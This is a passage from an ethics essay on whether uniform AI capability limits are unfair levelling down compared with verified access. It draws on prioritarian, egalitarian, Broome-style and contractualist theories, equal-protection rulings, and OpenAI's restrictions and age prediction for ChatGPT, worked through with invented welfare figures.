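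A prioritarian can reply that only the total matters. Porter (2011) argues in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection* that Persson's argument depends on the claim that anyone indifferent to changes in the average must also be indifferent to changes in the total, which is hard to believe. Persson (2011) answered in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare* that the priority view has a stranger implication. It favours spreading a quantity of welfare over as many people as possible, so that each gets a tiny benefit, and he argues that on this view the spread would still be better in one respect if the quantity shrank. The view even implies that it would be better in one respect for a solitary person to have lower welfare, which egalitarians need not say. Persson does not find the levelling-down objection serious against either prioritarianism or egalitarianism.

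The two views can also differ when somebody does gain. In Temkin's lecture, a space traveller can delay her journey to divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet that could use it. The people there are equally well off in both versions of the case, but in one they have been luckier than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they have been unluckier. A prioritarian thinks the traveller has equally strong reasons to help in both versions. Temkin thinks she should be willing to sacrifice more for the unlucky planet, and reports that many people agree. Anyone who agrees with him should probably also accept that an ordinary user's complaint about a weak model gets stronger when other people receive a powerful one, even if his own model hasn't changed.

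### How much weight equality can bear

For a pluralist, the practical question is how much equality weighs against welfare. The four policies from the earlier example allow a rough calculation. Each policy's score is:

score = total welfare − w × summed shortfalls

A group's shortfall is how far it is behind the best-off group, and w is the amount of welfare that one point of shortfall cancels out. Under policy A, ordinary users are 25 points behind specialists and outsiders are 64 points behind, so the total shortfall is 89 points.

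| Policy | Total welfare | Summed shortfalls | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full capability for all | 211 | 89 | 193.2 | 166.5 | 122 |
| B: verified access | 210 | 75 | 195 | 172.5 | 135 |
| C: a uniform limit that works | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| D: a uniform limit that stops no misuse | 156 | 24 | 151.2 | 144 | 132 |

Going from A to D costs 55 points of welfare and removes 65 points of shortfall, so D beats A only if w exceeds 55/65, or about 0.85. Going from B to C costs 30 points of welfare and removes 75 points of shortfall, so C beats B if w exceeds 0.4. At a w of 0.5, concern for equality would therefore lead someone to choose a working uniform limit (C) over verified access (B), but not to accept a limit that protects nobody (D), which is the policy critics find absurd.

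The result depends on which gaps are unfair. If ordinary users are behind specialists only because they chose other careers, their 35 points of shortfall under B should not count. The remaining shortfall is 40, so C beats B only if w exceeds 0.75.

If identity checks were perfect, outsiders would have 60 points under both policies, so moving from B to C would be levelling down. It would take 35 points from specialists but remove 70 points of shortfall, because both other groups would catch up with them. Anyone who set w above 0.5 would then think levelling down better overall, not just in one respect. A pluralist who never wants to recommend levelling down must therefore keep w at 0.5 or below when there are three groups. In the original example, she can then prefer C to B only if w is between 0.4 and 0.5.

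Gustafsson (2020) shows in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that this ceiling falls as the population grows. He uses the Additive Individual-Complaints Measure, which is based on Temkin's work. It adds up the absolute differences in well-being between every distinct pair of people, leaving out any that are the worse-off person's fault.

Suppose that one person has two units of well-being and everyone else, in a population of n people, has one. She is one unit ahead of each of the others, so the inequality adds up to n − 1. Levelling her down costs one unit of well-being and removes all of it. To avoid recommending this, an egalitarian needs:

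w × (n − 1) < 1, or w < 1/(n − 1)

The ceiling is 0.5 with three people, as in the example with three groups, and 0.001 with 1,001 people. Because the population can be any size, Gustafsson concludes that on this measure the weight of inequality relative to well-being must be zero or arbitrarily close to it.

His measure gives slightly different thresholds for the four policies because it also counts the gaps between ordinary users and outsiders. With one person in each group, D beats A if w exceeds about 0.69, and C beats B if w exceeds 0.375. With 1,000 people in each group, there is a thousand times as much welfare but a million times as many unequal pairs, so the thresholds fall to about 0.00069 and 0.000375. For 3,000 people, w can be no higher than about 0.000333 if the measure is never to favour levelling down. On these figures, that is slightly too low for C to beat B.

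Egalitarians can avoid this result by measuring inequality with the average of the differences between people instead of their sum, or with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality that adjusts for population size. But they would have to give up the idea that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another through no fault of her own, it should be even worse for two people to be in that position. Gustafsson notes that Temkin found this idea compelling.

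David O'Brien (2018) similarly argues in *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* that pluralists who judge acts by their outcomes cannot consistently hold all three of the following claims: that levelling down is impermissible, that inequality has more than trivial importance, and that the most plausible measures of its badness are right. He proposes placing equality within a moral theory that does not judge acts by outcomes alone. Such a theory could say that blinding people is wrong even if it makes the world fairer. A prohibition on harming people gives weaker grounds for objecting to a developer who merely declines to provide a capability, unless the developer owes it to them.

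### Fairness as satisfying claims in proportion

Temkin's comparative fairness concerns how well people's lives go. Broome's theory is closer to a developer's problem, because it is about how to distribute a particular good among people who have claims to it. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that a claim is a special kind of reason why someone should have a good, because it is a duty owed to that person. For example, ill people have a claim to see a doctor. Someone who needs an onion for her dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped in the past, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

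Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. This rule does not specify how much anyone should receive. If two patients have equal claims to a medicine, giving them equal amounts is perfectly fair, even if the amount is zero. If there is only one dose and it cannot be split, the only perfectly fair choice is to give it to neither. A lottery is second best, because it gives the patients equal chances but leaves one without the medicine.

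Broome thinks the doctor should give the dose to one of the patients rather than throw it away, even though treating neither would be fairer. In his view, claims create a requirement to satisfy them that is separate from fairness, and the benefits of doing so can outweigh it. Piller gives an example of the opposite case, in which children who cannot agree on a family outing may turn down a lottery because they would rather stay at home than see a sibling win.

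For AI models, the theory supports uniform limits less than it first appears to. Suppose a virologist's claim to use a capability is three times as strong as a hobbyist's. It would be fair to give her thirty hours of use and him ten, or her three and him one, or neither of them any, but it would be unfair to give them ten each. A developer that withholds the capability completely is perfectly fair to both, but one that gives them the same reduced version is perfectly fair only if their claims are equally strong. If specialists have stronger claims, verified access may be fairer than the uniform limit in policy C.

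Critics object to the idea that fairness can be complete when nobody gets anything. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, sees problems in treating fairness as purely relative and in holding that fairness does not itself require anyone to satisfy the claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker proposed that fairness requires satisfying claims proportionately and as fully as possible, which would rule out giving nothing to anyone when something is available. Piller answers that fairness is a relation between people, like being equally rich, and that nobody can tell whether two people are equally rich by looking at how much one of them has.

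Both sides agree that people ought to satisfy claims where they can, so the dispute is partly about the word "unfair". It still affects what complaint a virologist with a strong claim can make when a developer withholds a capability from everybody. On Hooker's account, the developer has treated her unfairly, while on Broome's it has neglected her claim without being unfair to her.

Hooker also objected to Broome's use of weighted lotteries, in which people with stronger claims get better chances. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, it seems wrong to give him even one chance in a thousand. Piller agrees that such a lottery could have a very unfair outcome, since the person with the much weaker claim might get the medicine. For that reason, Piller argues, Broome can recommend lotteries only when claims are closer in strength.

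### Whether users have a claim to a capability

All of this assumes that users have claims. A paying customer has a claim to the service she bought, but few customers have bought a promise of expert help with viruses. Need is a less certain basis for a claim. A vaccine researcher may badly need the capability, but that doesn't mean one particular company owes it to her, although her case is stronger if no other company can supply it and lives depend on her work. Broome also counts debts of gratitude as a source of claims, so someone could argue that developers owe something to the people whose writing they used to train their models, though it is not obvious that they owe them access to dangerous capabilities.

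If users have no claim to the capability, Broome's theory doesn't settle how a developer should distribute it. Neither a uniform limit nor verified access is unfair to any user, including those who fail the checks. Equality doesn't count in favour of a uniform limit either, because there are no claims to treat equally.

Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, regards this kind of gap as a fault in the theory. If fairness is only about satisfying claims, it cannot guide people in distributing goods that nobody has a claim to, and people cannot have a claim to fair treatment itself. In Tomlin's example, a divorced father takes one daughter to the zoo but not her younger sister or the neighbour's daughter. Only the younger sister seems to have a complaint. Perhaps she has a claim to whatever her sister gets, or a claim to fair treatment from her father. Either way, the claim comes from equality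 and not from any prior right to visit the zoo.

A customer could make a similar complaint. The developer may not owe her advanced help with virology, but if it gives this help to another customer for no good reason, she can ask why it treats them differently. Her case is weaker than the daughter's, because companies do not have the duties of parents. The developer can answer her by showing that the other customer passed a safety check open to both. It can also withdraw the help from both, which fully satisfies her claim if she claims only equal treatment.

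### Equal treatment by withdrawal in law

Governments often owe people equal treatment when providing benefits that they need not provide. When an American court finds that a government has distributed a benefit unequally, it can extend the benefit to everyone or take it away from everyone. Dorf on Law's *Equal Protection and Leveling Down as Schadenfreude* (2017) names *Heckler v. Mathews* as the leading case on this choice. In that 1984 case, the Supreme Court allowed a man to challenge a pension rule that favoured women, even though he would get no money if he won. The Court reasoned that discrimination can injure people by stigmatising them, apart from any benefit they lose. If so, withdrawing a benefit from everyone can help somebody, and even someone who accepts the person-affecting claim could approve of it.

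In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), withdrawal did the opposite. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had five public swimming pools in 1962, four for white people and one for Black people. After a court ruled against segregation, the city opened its parks to everyone but closed four of the pools and gave up its lease on the fifth. The city said it could not run integrated pools safely and economically, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Palmer v. Thompson Historic Case*.

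The Supreme Court upheld the closures five to four. Eisenberg (1986) explains in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)* that the majority held that a law does not violate equal protection solely because of the motives of the people who voted for it. Decisions in 1976 and 1977 undermined this view of motive, but the Court has never overturned the ruling.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought closing the pools expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to associate with white people. Both races lost their pools, but the closures insulted only Black residents. Judge John Minor Wisdom, dissenting when the case was before the appeals court, had warned that Black residents would now hesitate to challenge segregation elsewhere, because they risked losing even the segregated facilities they had. If governments can respond to a complaint by withdrawing the benefit, people have a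 reason not to complain.

*Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) concerned unmarried American citizens who had children abroad with foreign partners. To pass on citizenship, a mother needed to have lived in the United States for one year beforehand. *Leveling Down Gender Equality* (2020) gives the requirement for fathers as five years. The Supreme Court held that this difference violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sessions v. Morales-Santana*. Six of the eight justices who took part supported that opinion, and the other two agreed only with part of the result. Luis Ramón Morales-Santana, who claimed citizenship through his late father, had won the argument about equality, and nobody suspected the judges of hostility to him.

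He did not get the shorter period. The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) acknowledged that courts ordinarily prefer to extend a benefit, but said the choice depends on what the legislature intended. The five-year requirement was the general rule, which also covered married couples with one foreign partner, and the one-year period was an exception for unmarried mothers. Extending the exception to unmarried fathers would have left married couples worse off than unmarried ones. The Court therefore applied the five-year requirement to unmarried mothers in future cases, until Congress decided otherwise.

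The ruling removed a stereotype from the law, which may have had some value for fathers, but it harmed children who could no longer get citizenship from their mothers. Take Care's *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy* argues that the decision will leave more children without any nationality, because some countries do not let unmarried mothers pass on theirs. *Leveling Down Gender Equality* argues that denying the plaintiff meaningful relief weakened the meaning of equality itself. A father in the same position would now have little reason to spend years in court, an incentive similar to the one in Jackson despite the very different motives.

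In *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, Brake (2004) had already argued that courts accepted levelling down too readily as a cure for discrimination. She proposed asking what withdrawing a benefit expresses, and whether it is compatible with equal concern for the people involved. On her account, levelling down can be a strategy for preserving social stratification, and can leave the injuries of the original discrimination unremedied. The closures in Jackson clearly fail this test. The citizenship ruling is a closer case, because it treated mothers and fathers alike and insulted neither.

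Brake's test also distinguishes between cases with the same welfare outcomes. A developer that limits a capability for everyone because it cannot tell which users are dangerous expresses no contempt for any of them, even if the limit protects nobody. A developer that withdraws a feature to avoid making it work for a disadvantaged group expresses a worse attitude. No one gains in either case, but in the second, people in the disadvantaged group have an additional complaint.

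The University of California, Berkeley, faced a similar choice over its free online lectures. Two employees of Gallaudet University, which serves deaf students, had complained that people with disabilities could not use many of the recordings, for example because they lacked accurate captions. In August 2016, the US Department of Justice found that Berkeley was violating disability law and asked it to make the material accessible. In March 2017, Berkeley announced that it would instead remove more than 20,000 older video and audio files from public view, citing the cost of fixing them. Its students and staff could still log in to see them.

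Berkeley did not seem to want to exclude deaf people, and it promised to make its new public material accessible. But the removal made no more lectures accessible to deaf viewers, took thousands away from hearing members of the public, and gave other universities a reason to publish less. The two complainants had asked for captions. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Berkeley agreed to make most of its existing online material accessible, which brought the equality they had wanted without taking lectures from anyone else.

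## The case that limits protect people who would be worse off

AI developers usually limit their models to protect people, and if a limit works, somebody benefits. Outsiders may escape a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, or a vulnerable user may come to less harm. Berkeley's removal of its lectures, by contrast, made nobody safer. Defenders of limits can therefore reply that most limits are not levelling down. Someone who accepts the levelling-down objection can still approve of a limit that inconveniences a virologist and saves a stranger's life.

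Whether limits prevent harm is an empirical question, but even if they do, they leave other people worse off. In the four-policy example, even moving from full capability for all (A) to verified access (B) means outsiders gain 19 points and users lose 20. To choose between these policies, a developer has to decide how to weigh the outsiders' gain against the users' loss.

### Adding up gains and losses

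Three simple rules each put a different policy first.

| Policy | Total welfare | Sum of square roots | Welfare of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full capability for all | 211 | 24.66 | 36 |
| B: verified access | 210 | 24.91 | 55 |
| C: a uniform limit that works | 180 | 23.24 | 60 |

Utilitarians choose A because it has the highest total welfare, but it leads B by only one point, and that lead depends on the three groups being the same size. If outsiders were ten times as numerous as either of the other groups, the totals would be 535 for A, 705 for B and 720 for C. Each outsider gains 5 points under C compared with B, and each specialist loses 35, so C has the higher total when there are more than seven outsiders for every specialist. Real outsiders vastly outnumber virologists, which strengthens the case for strict limits if the average outsider is in as much danger as the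 figures assume.

Many people object that the total ignores who gets the benefits. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, imagined a choice between helping Tom, a stranger who is very badly off, and giving a slightly larger benefit to Ted, who is very well off. A utilitarian has to help Ted. *Prioritarianism* describes John Rawls's view that utilitarians apply one person's way of making choices to a whole society. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but the outsider who loses under policy A is not the specialist who gains. Utilitarians can answer that suffering is just as bad whoever feels it. Parfit found this answer plausible but didn't think it was true.

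Taking square roots is one way to make a benefit matter more when its recipient is worse off, as the priority view requires. Raising an outsider from 36 to 37 adds about 0.083 to the sum, while raising a specialist from 99 to 100 adds about 0.050. This difference puts B ahead of A, but C comes last even though it is the best policy for the worse off. Compared with B, C takes seven points from specialists for each point it gives outsiders, and over that range an outsider's point adds only about 1.15 times as much to the sum as a specialist's.

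The priority view doesn't require square roots, and a steeper formula could put C first, but it would have to be very steep. If the weight of a small benefit falls as a fixed power of the recipient's welfare, C overtakes B only when a small benefit to someone at 50 counts about 450 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. With square roots, it counts about 1.4 times as much. Few people would accept a ratio of 450 when deciding how to spend a health budget.

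Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, proposes giving extra weight to people because they are worse off than others, not because their welfare is low in absolute terms, though she does not think inequality is bad in itself. With invented weights of three for the worst-off group's welfare, two for the middle group's and one for the best-off group's, A scores 358, B 380 and C 360. C ranks above A but below B, and would rank above B only if the worst off counted more than seven times as much as the best off.

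Under a rule that considers only the worst-off group, C is the best option. But it would still be the best option if outsiders gained only a hundredth of a point and specialists lost 35 points. The rule also ranks A equal to D, the uniform limit that stops no misuse, because outsiders have 36 points under both. Its defenders can break such ties by comparing the next-worst-off group, which favours A because ordinary users have 75 points under A and 60 under D, but specialists would still lose 35 points under C.

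Concern for the worst off does not always favour strict limits either. The worst off include very ill people, some of whom are waiting for a drug that a researcher could develop sooner with the full model. If a limit delayed the drug by a year, these patients might lose more than other outsiders gained from being protected against attacks. The invented figures leave this out because they include only the harm that misuse could do to outsiders. A developer applying any of these rules to a real limit would have to count both effects.

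### Comparing complaints one by one

Contractualists try to avoid adding up welfare across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an action is right if we can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject, as Suikkanen summarises the theory. Each person who would do badly under a policy has a complaint against it. A developer who follows this approach compares these complaints individually and looks for the policy whose strongest complaint is weaker than the strongest complaint against any alternative.

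A simple measure of someone's complaint is how much better off she would be under whichever of the three policies suits her best.

| Policy | Specialists' complaint | Ordinary users' complaint | Outsiders' complaint | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |

On this measure, B is the easiest policy to justify and C is the hardest. A contractualist may also treat a complaint as stronger when the person making it is badly off, which would count further against A. But she would have to treat an outsider's loss of 5 points as a stronger complaint than a specialist's loss of 35 to prefer C to B.

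The number of people with a complaint makes no difference. In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in a television station has fallen on a worker and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

A developer could use the same argument to defend refusing to explain how to make a poison. The refusal takes very little from each of many curious users, while an answer could lead to someone's death. Someone who adds up welfare across people might disagree. If an unanswered question lowers each user's welfare by a thousandth of a point and a death lowers the total by 60 points, the losses of more than 60,000 users would outweigh one death.

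The number of people affected is harder to ignore when the smaller losses are serious too. If a limit saved one life but left a million people without treatment that would have saved their sight, a strict contractualist would still have to side with the one person, because death is worse than blindness. Many philosophers take a middle position, that smaller losses can add up to outweigh a grave one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. On this view, unsatisfied curiosity could never outweigh a life, however many people were affected, but enough cases of lost eyesight could. The developer would therefore need to know what people wanted the blocked answers for, as well as how many it had blocked.

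### Prospects and victims

The outsiders' figures may be averages of very different outcomes. Suppose misuse kills some outsiders, leaving them with 0 points, and the rest have 60. An average of 55 under policy B then means that one in twelve dies. Before anyone knows who will die, each outsider's prospects are 5 points worse than under C, so the comparison above still favours B. Afterwards, each victim has lost 60 points, a stronger complaint than the specialist's 40 against C, so a contractualist who considers the victims' losses would choose C.

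Philosophers call judging by prospects the ex ante view and judging by what actually happens to people the ex post view. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice as a dilemma. If actual outcomes count, the risks that most public policy creates are hard to justify. In the example, the victim's complaint would be just as strong if B killed only one outsider in a billion. But if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

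Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case about a virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a lasting injury. Another would give each child an excellent chance of full health and a small chance of death. It seems reasonable for a parent to prefer the second for her own child, even though some children will die. Rüger rejects Frick's view and recommends an amended ex post one. One worry is that judging by prospects favours identified people over unidentified ones. A developer who reasoned this way might do more to protect one known stalking target than to prevent a hundred deaths among millions who each face a tiny risk.

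Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. This seems well suited to outsiders, who face the risk of misuse without using the model, though they may benefit from research that others do with it. The children in Frick's case, by contrast, face the second vaccine's risk in return for a benefit to themselves.

Compensation could help in some cases. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines routine risks from socially beneficial activities, which it distinguishes from the large, one-off risks that Frick discusses. Everyday AI-assisted fraud is closer to a routine risk, and a developer could in principle compensate its victims, though it could not compensate people who died in an engineered epidemic.

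Rare catastrophes pose another difficulty for contractualists. Suppose that one kind of misuse gives each of 50 million people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, so about 50 will die. Another kind has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 50 million at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths. But someone will almost certainly die in the first case, while almost certainly no one will die in the second.

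On the ex ante view, each person's complaint is tiny in both cases, and a modest benefit from the model could outweigh it. On the ex post view, the result depends largely on whether the catastrophe's low probability weakens its victims' complaints. If it doesn't, even a remote chance of a death could rule out almost any technology. If it does, each complaint is a millionth as strong, and a contractualist who never adds complaints together cannot offset this by counting all 50 million of them. Refusing to add complaints together was attractive in the television worker's case, but it makes contractualism a poor guide to limits on pandemic risk. A utilitarian counts 50 expected deaths in both cases.

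Prioritarians also have to choose between prospects and outcomes. In another of Parfit's cases, one of Tom and Ted is at 10 and the other is at 80, but nobody knows which is which. We could raise whoever is worse off from 10 to 20, or whoever is better off from 80 to 91. Each man has an even chance of being either, so the first option raises his expected level by 5 points and the second by 5.5. Parfit would choose the first, even though it gives both men worse prospects, because it is better for the one who is in fact very badly off. A limit that slightly worsened everyone's prospects could likewise be right if it helped those who would otherwise have been victims.

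Taking the square root of each person's actual outcome, instead of the group's average, weakens the case for full capability. If misuse kills two in five outsiders under A and one in twelve under B, and the surviving outsiders have 60 points each, A's score falls from 24.66 to 23.31 and B's falls from 24.91 to 24.59. C stays at 23.24 because everyone there has 60 points. B still scores highest, but A loses nearly all of its lead over C.

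### When a capability is worth more because others lack it

Limits can also help people whom misuse would never have harmed, if the capability is a positional good, meaning that its value to each holder depends on how much of it others have. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006) used this idea to defend some forms of levelling down. According to the abstract in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), reducing a positional good for those who have most of it may make other people better off in absolute terms with respect to other goods, and perhaps overall.

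Suppose two equally able people apply for one job, each with a 50% chance of getting it. If one prepares with a much stronger AI model, her chance might rise to 80%, leaving the other with 20%. Taking the model away gives nobody better AI, but it raises the second applicant's chance back to 50%. This levels down access to AI without levelling down welfare, because the second applicant gains.

People can accept this without valuing equality for its own sake. Cass describes how those who care only about the badly off, or about everyone having enough, may have reason to reduce inequality in positional goods, since this can be the best or only way to help. The philosopher Christopher Freiman sets out the same argument in terms of priority in *Priority and Position*, then disputes it. Brighouse and Swift also thought fair competition could justify levelling down positional goods.

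But they noted that many goods also have non-positional value, and that unequal shares can leave someone worse off in one respect but better off overall. The applicant who didn't get the job might take a medicine that the winner helped develop with the stronger model. In the example of the policies, ordinary users would have to gain 30 points from the move to C for C to match B in total welfare. Specialists' rivals would have to gain nearly everything that specialists lost, which would happen only if the capability did little besides help specialists beat them.

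The positional argument applies most closely to competition for jobs, at least when the model helps people get hired rather than do the work. Exams, lawsuits and share trading are similar, since one side's advantage is usually the other's disadvantage. Developers do not restrict these uses for safety reasons, so the argument gives little support to existing limits.

Finding software flaws is positional between attackers and defenders, because a flaw is worth little to an attacker once a defender has fixed it. Defenders also gain in absolute terms when attackers have weaker tools. This is a reason to keep the capability from attackers, but not from everyone, because the specialists under verified access are supposed to be defenders, and weakening them helps attackers. A fix also protects everybody who uses the software. A uniform limit might help a less well-equipped security researcher who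 competes for the rewards companies offer for reporting flaws first, but it would leave people who rely on the software less secure.

Medical advice is mostly not positional. A correct diagnosis is worth just as much to a patient when her neighbour gets one too. Some advice, such as how to move up a waiting list, is an exception, but making medical advice worse for the best-placed users would generally help nobody else. Anyone who wants to restrict it needs to show that the advice itself does harm.

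Status is positional in any field. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, quotes Rawls's observation that not everyone can have the highest rank. He argues that the best reasons for reducing inequality concern its effects on relations between people, such as stigmatising those with less, damaging their self-respect and putting them in others' power. If being refused a model marked people as untrustworthy, a uniform limit could spare them a real harm. That harm is probably small when only a few specialists have the stronger model and most people have never heard of it, and likely larger when a check gives the model to some of the people who want it and refuses others.

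### ChatGPT's restrictions for users in distress

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) quotes him as acknowledging that this made the chatbot less useful or enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems. He said the seriousness of the issue justified this loss. He added that OpenAI now had new tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*.

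Two weeks later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that such conversations are hard to detect.

At the 0.15% rate, a million users include 1,500 who may be suicidal. If the restrictions lowered the welfare of each of the other 998,500 users by one point, the 1,500 would have to gain about 666 points on average for total welfare to rise. If the loss were only a hundredth of a point, an average gain of about 6.7 points would be enough. A utilitarian therefore cannot judge the restrictions without knowing the size of a small loss that is very hard to measure. A contractualist needs less precision, because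 a user who has a dull conversation has a much weaker complaint than one whose death could have been prevented.

However, limits don't divide users neatly into vulnerable people who gain and healthy people who lose. Windows Central reports that some users told Altman an earlier, warmer version of ChatGPT had been good for their mental health, though they could see why it was bad for other people's. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, users complained of losing friendships and romantic relationships with the chatbot. Almost six thousand people signed a petition to keep the old model, according to Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. Some of them may have been lonely or unwell, so even someone who cares most about the worst off has to weigh the protection limits offer such people against the harm they may do them.

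A user who is well today may be in distress next year. For her, the restrictions are partly a trade between her own possible futures, like insurance. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think such trades differ from trades between people. *Prioritarianism* describes their example of a healthy young adult who will soon develop either a slight or a very severe impairment, with equal probability. She can take a treatment for only one, must choose before she knows which she will have, and is indifferent between the treatments. They argue that a stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too. But if half of a group will have the slight impairment and half the severe one, they argue that the stranger should treat the severe one, because different people would gain and lose.

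The priority view gives the same answer in both cases, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve regard as a mistake. O'Neill replied that the young adult's indifference settles what is good for her but not what matters morally. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, a user's own judgement should count for more when a limit protects only her. This supports letting adults choose a less restricted chatbot, though a person in a crisis may choose badly, and people who were never at risk would still be giving something up to protect someone else.

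OpenAI has mainly responded by trying to identify the people who need protection. Altman said that the company would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company acknowledged that detecting such rare cases means tolerating some false positives. A detector that was right about 99% of at-risk users and 99% of everyone else would flag 1,485 of the 1,500 people at risk in every million users, but it would also wrongly flag 9,985 others.

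OpenAI later tried to reduce that problem by letting ChatGPT draw on short notes about signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In OpenAI's tests on its default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday chats with and without the notes. If these results hold outside OpenAI's own tests, they weaken the case for restricting everyone, because people at risk benefit while other users lose almost nothing apart from some privacy.

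Age is another way to separate users. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as how old an account is and what time of day its owner is active. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that when the company isn't sure, it applies the stricter settings, which limit material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users it judges to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

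ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes some adults for teenagers and restricts them accordingly. TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reported that paying adult subscribers were put in the teenage version soon after the January launch, and that some worried about handing over personal data to get out of it. OpenAI's internal testing found an error rate of about 10%, according to The Next Web (2026). Adults can prove their age with a selfie, but this check is not available for every account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Teenagers mistaken for adults get the adult version. Even teenagers in the right version may not get the promised protection, because some safeguards failed in tests by the group Common Sense Media, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

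Adults did not get all the freedom Altman had promised. He had planned to allow erotica for verified adults in December 2025, but OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* cites a Financial Times report that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Others think ChatGPT is still too permissive. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that the chatbot had coached users to harm themselves or others.

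Later that month, OpenAI announced a new limit for all users: ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, quotes the company as saying that this applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". The limit is meant to protect possible victims of a future attack, many of whom may never use ChatGPT, so identifying vulnerable users would not be enough. A historian of terrorism loses a convenient research tool for the sake of these possible victims. But the limit applies even to details that are available elsewhere online, where both the historian and someone planning an attack can still look them up.

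## The case for limiting only some users

If OpenAI could tell the historian apart from someone planning an attack, it could give her the details and withhold them from people it had not checked, as it would under verified access. If a developer can identify people who won't misuse a capability, withholding it from them prevents little or no misuse, so the limit should apply only to everyone else.

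People can accept this argument whatever they think about equality, because it relies only on the idea that nobody should bear a loss that does no good. To rebut it, a defender of uniform limits has to show that the checks let through too much misuse, or that favouring the people who pass them is unfair.

### What selection gains and what leakage costs

In the four-policy example, if the uniform limit that works (policy C) replaces verified access (policy B), each specialist loses 35 points and each outsider gains 5. The outsiders gain because the checks under B let some misuse through.

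When everyone has the full model, misuse costs each outsider 24 points. A loss of 5 points under B therefore means that about 21% of the harm remains. If s is the share that remains and n is the number of outsiders for each specialist, B produces more total welfare than C when:

24 × s × n < 35

At 21%, the threshold is seven outsiders per specialist, as before. If better checks reduced the share to 1%, the threshold would rise to about 145. The case for selection therefore depends heavily on how well the checks work.

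Attackers can get past the checks by lying in an application or stealing an approved user's account. Stricter checks make lying harder, but they also turn away more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them mean harm. A lenient check that stops 90% of attackers and admits 95% of honest applicants lets in one attacker and refuses about 500 honest people. A strict check that stops 99% of attackers but admits only 70% of honest applicants refuses about 3,000. On average, the strict check keeps out 0.9 more attackers but refuses about 2,500 more honest people. That might be a sensible trade if one attacker could start an epidemic, but it would make little sense if the worst an attacker could do was deface a website.

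The example also leaves out the protection that specialists give to outsiders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access to the company's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software. If such work were worth 5 points to each outsider, outsiders would have 60 points under B as well as C, and extending the limit to specialists would be levelling down. If it were worth more, outsiders would be better off under B. However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws has become the bottleneck.

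### How verified access works

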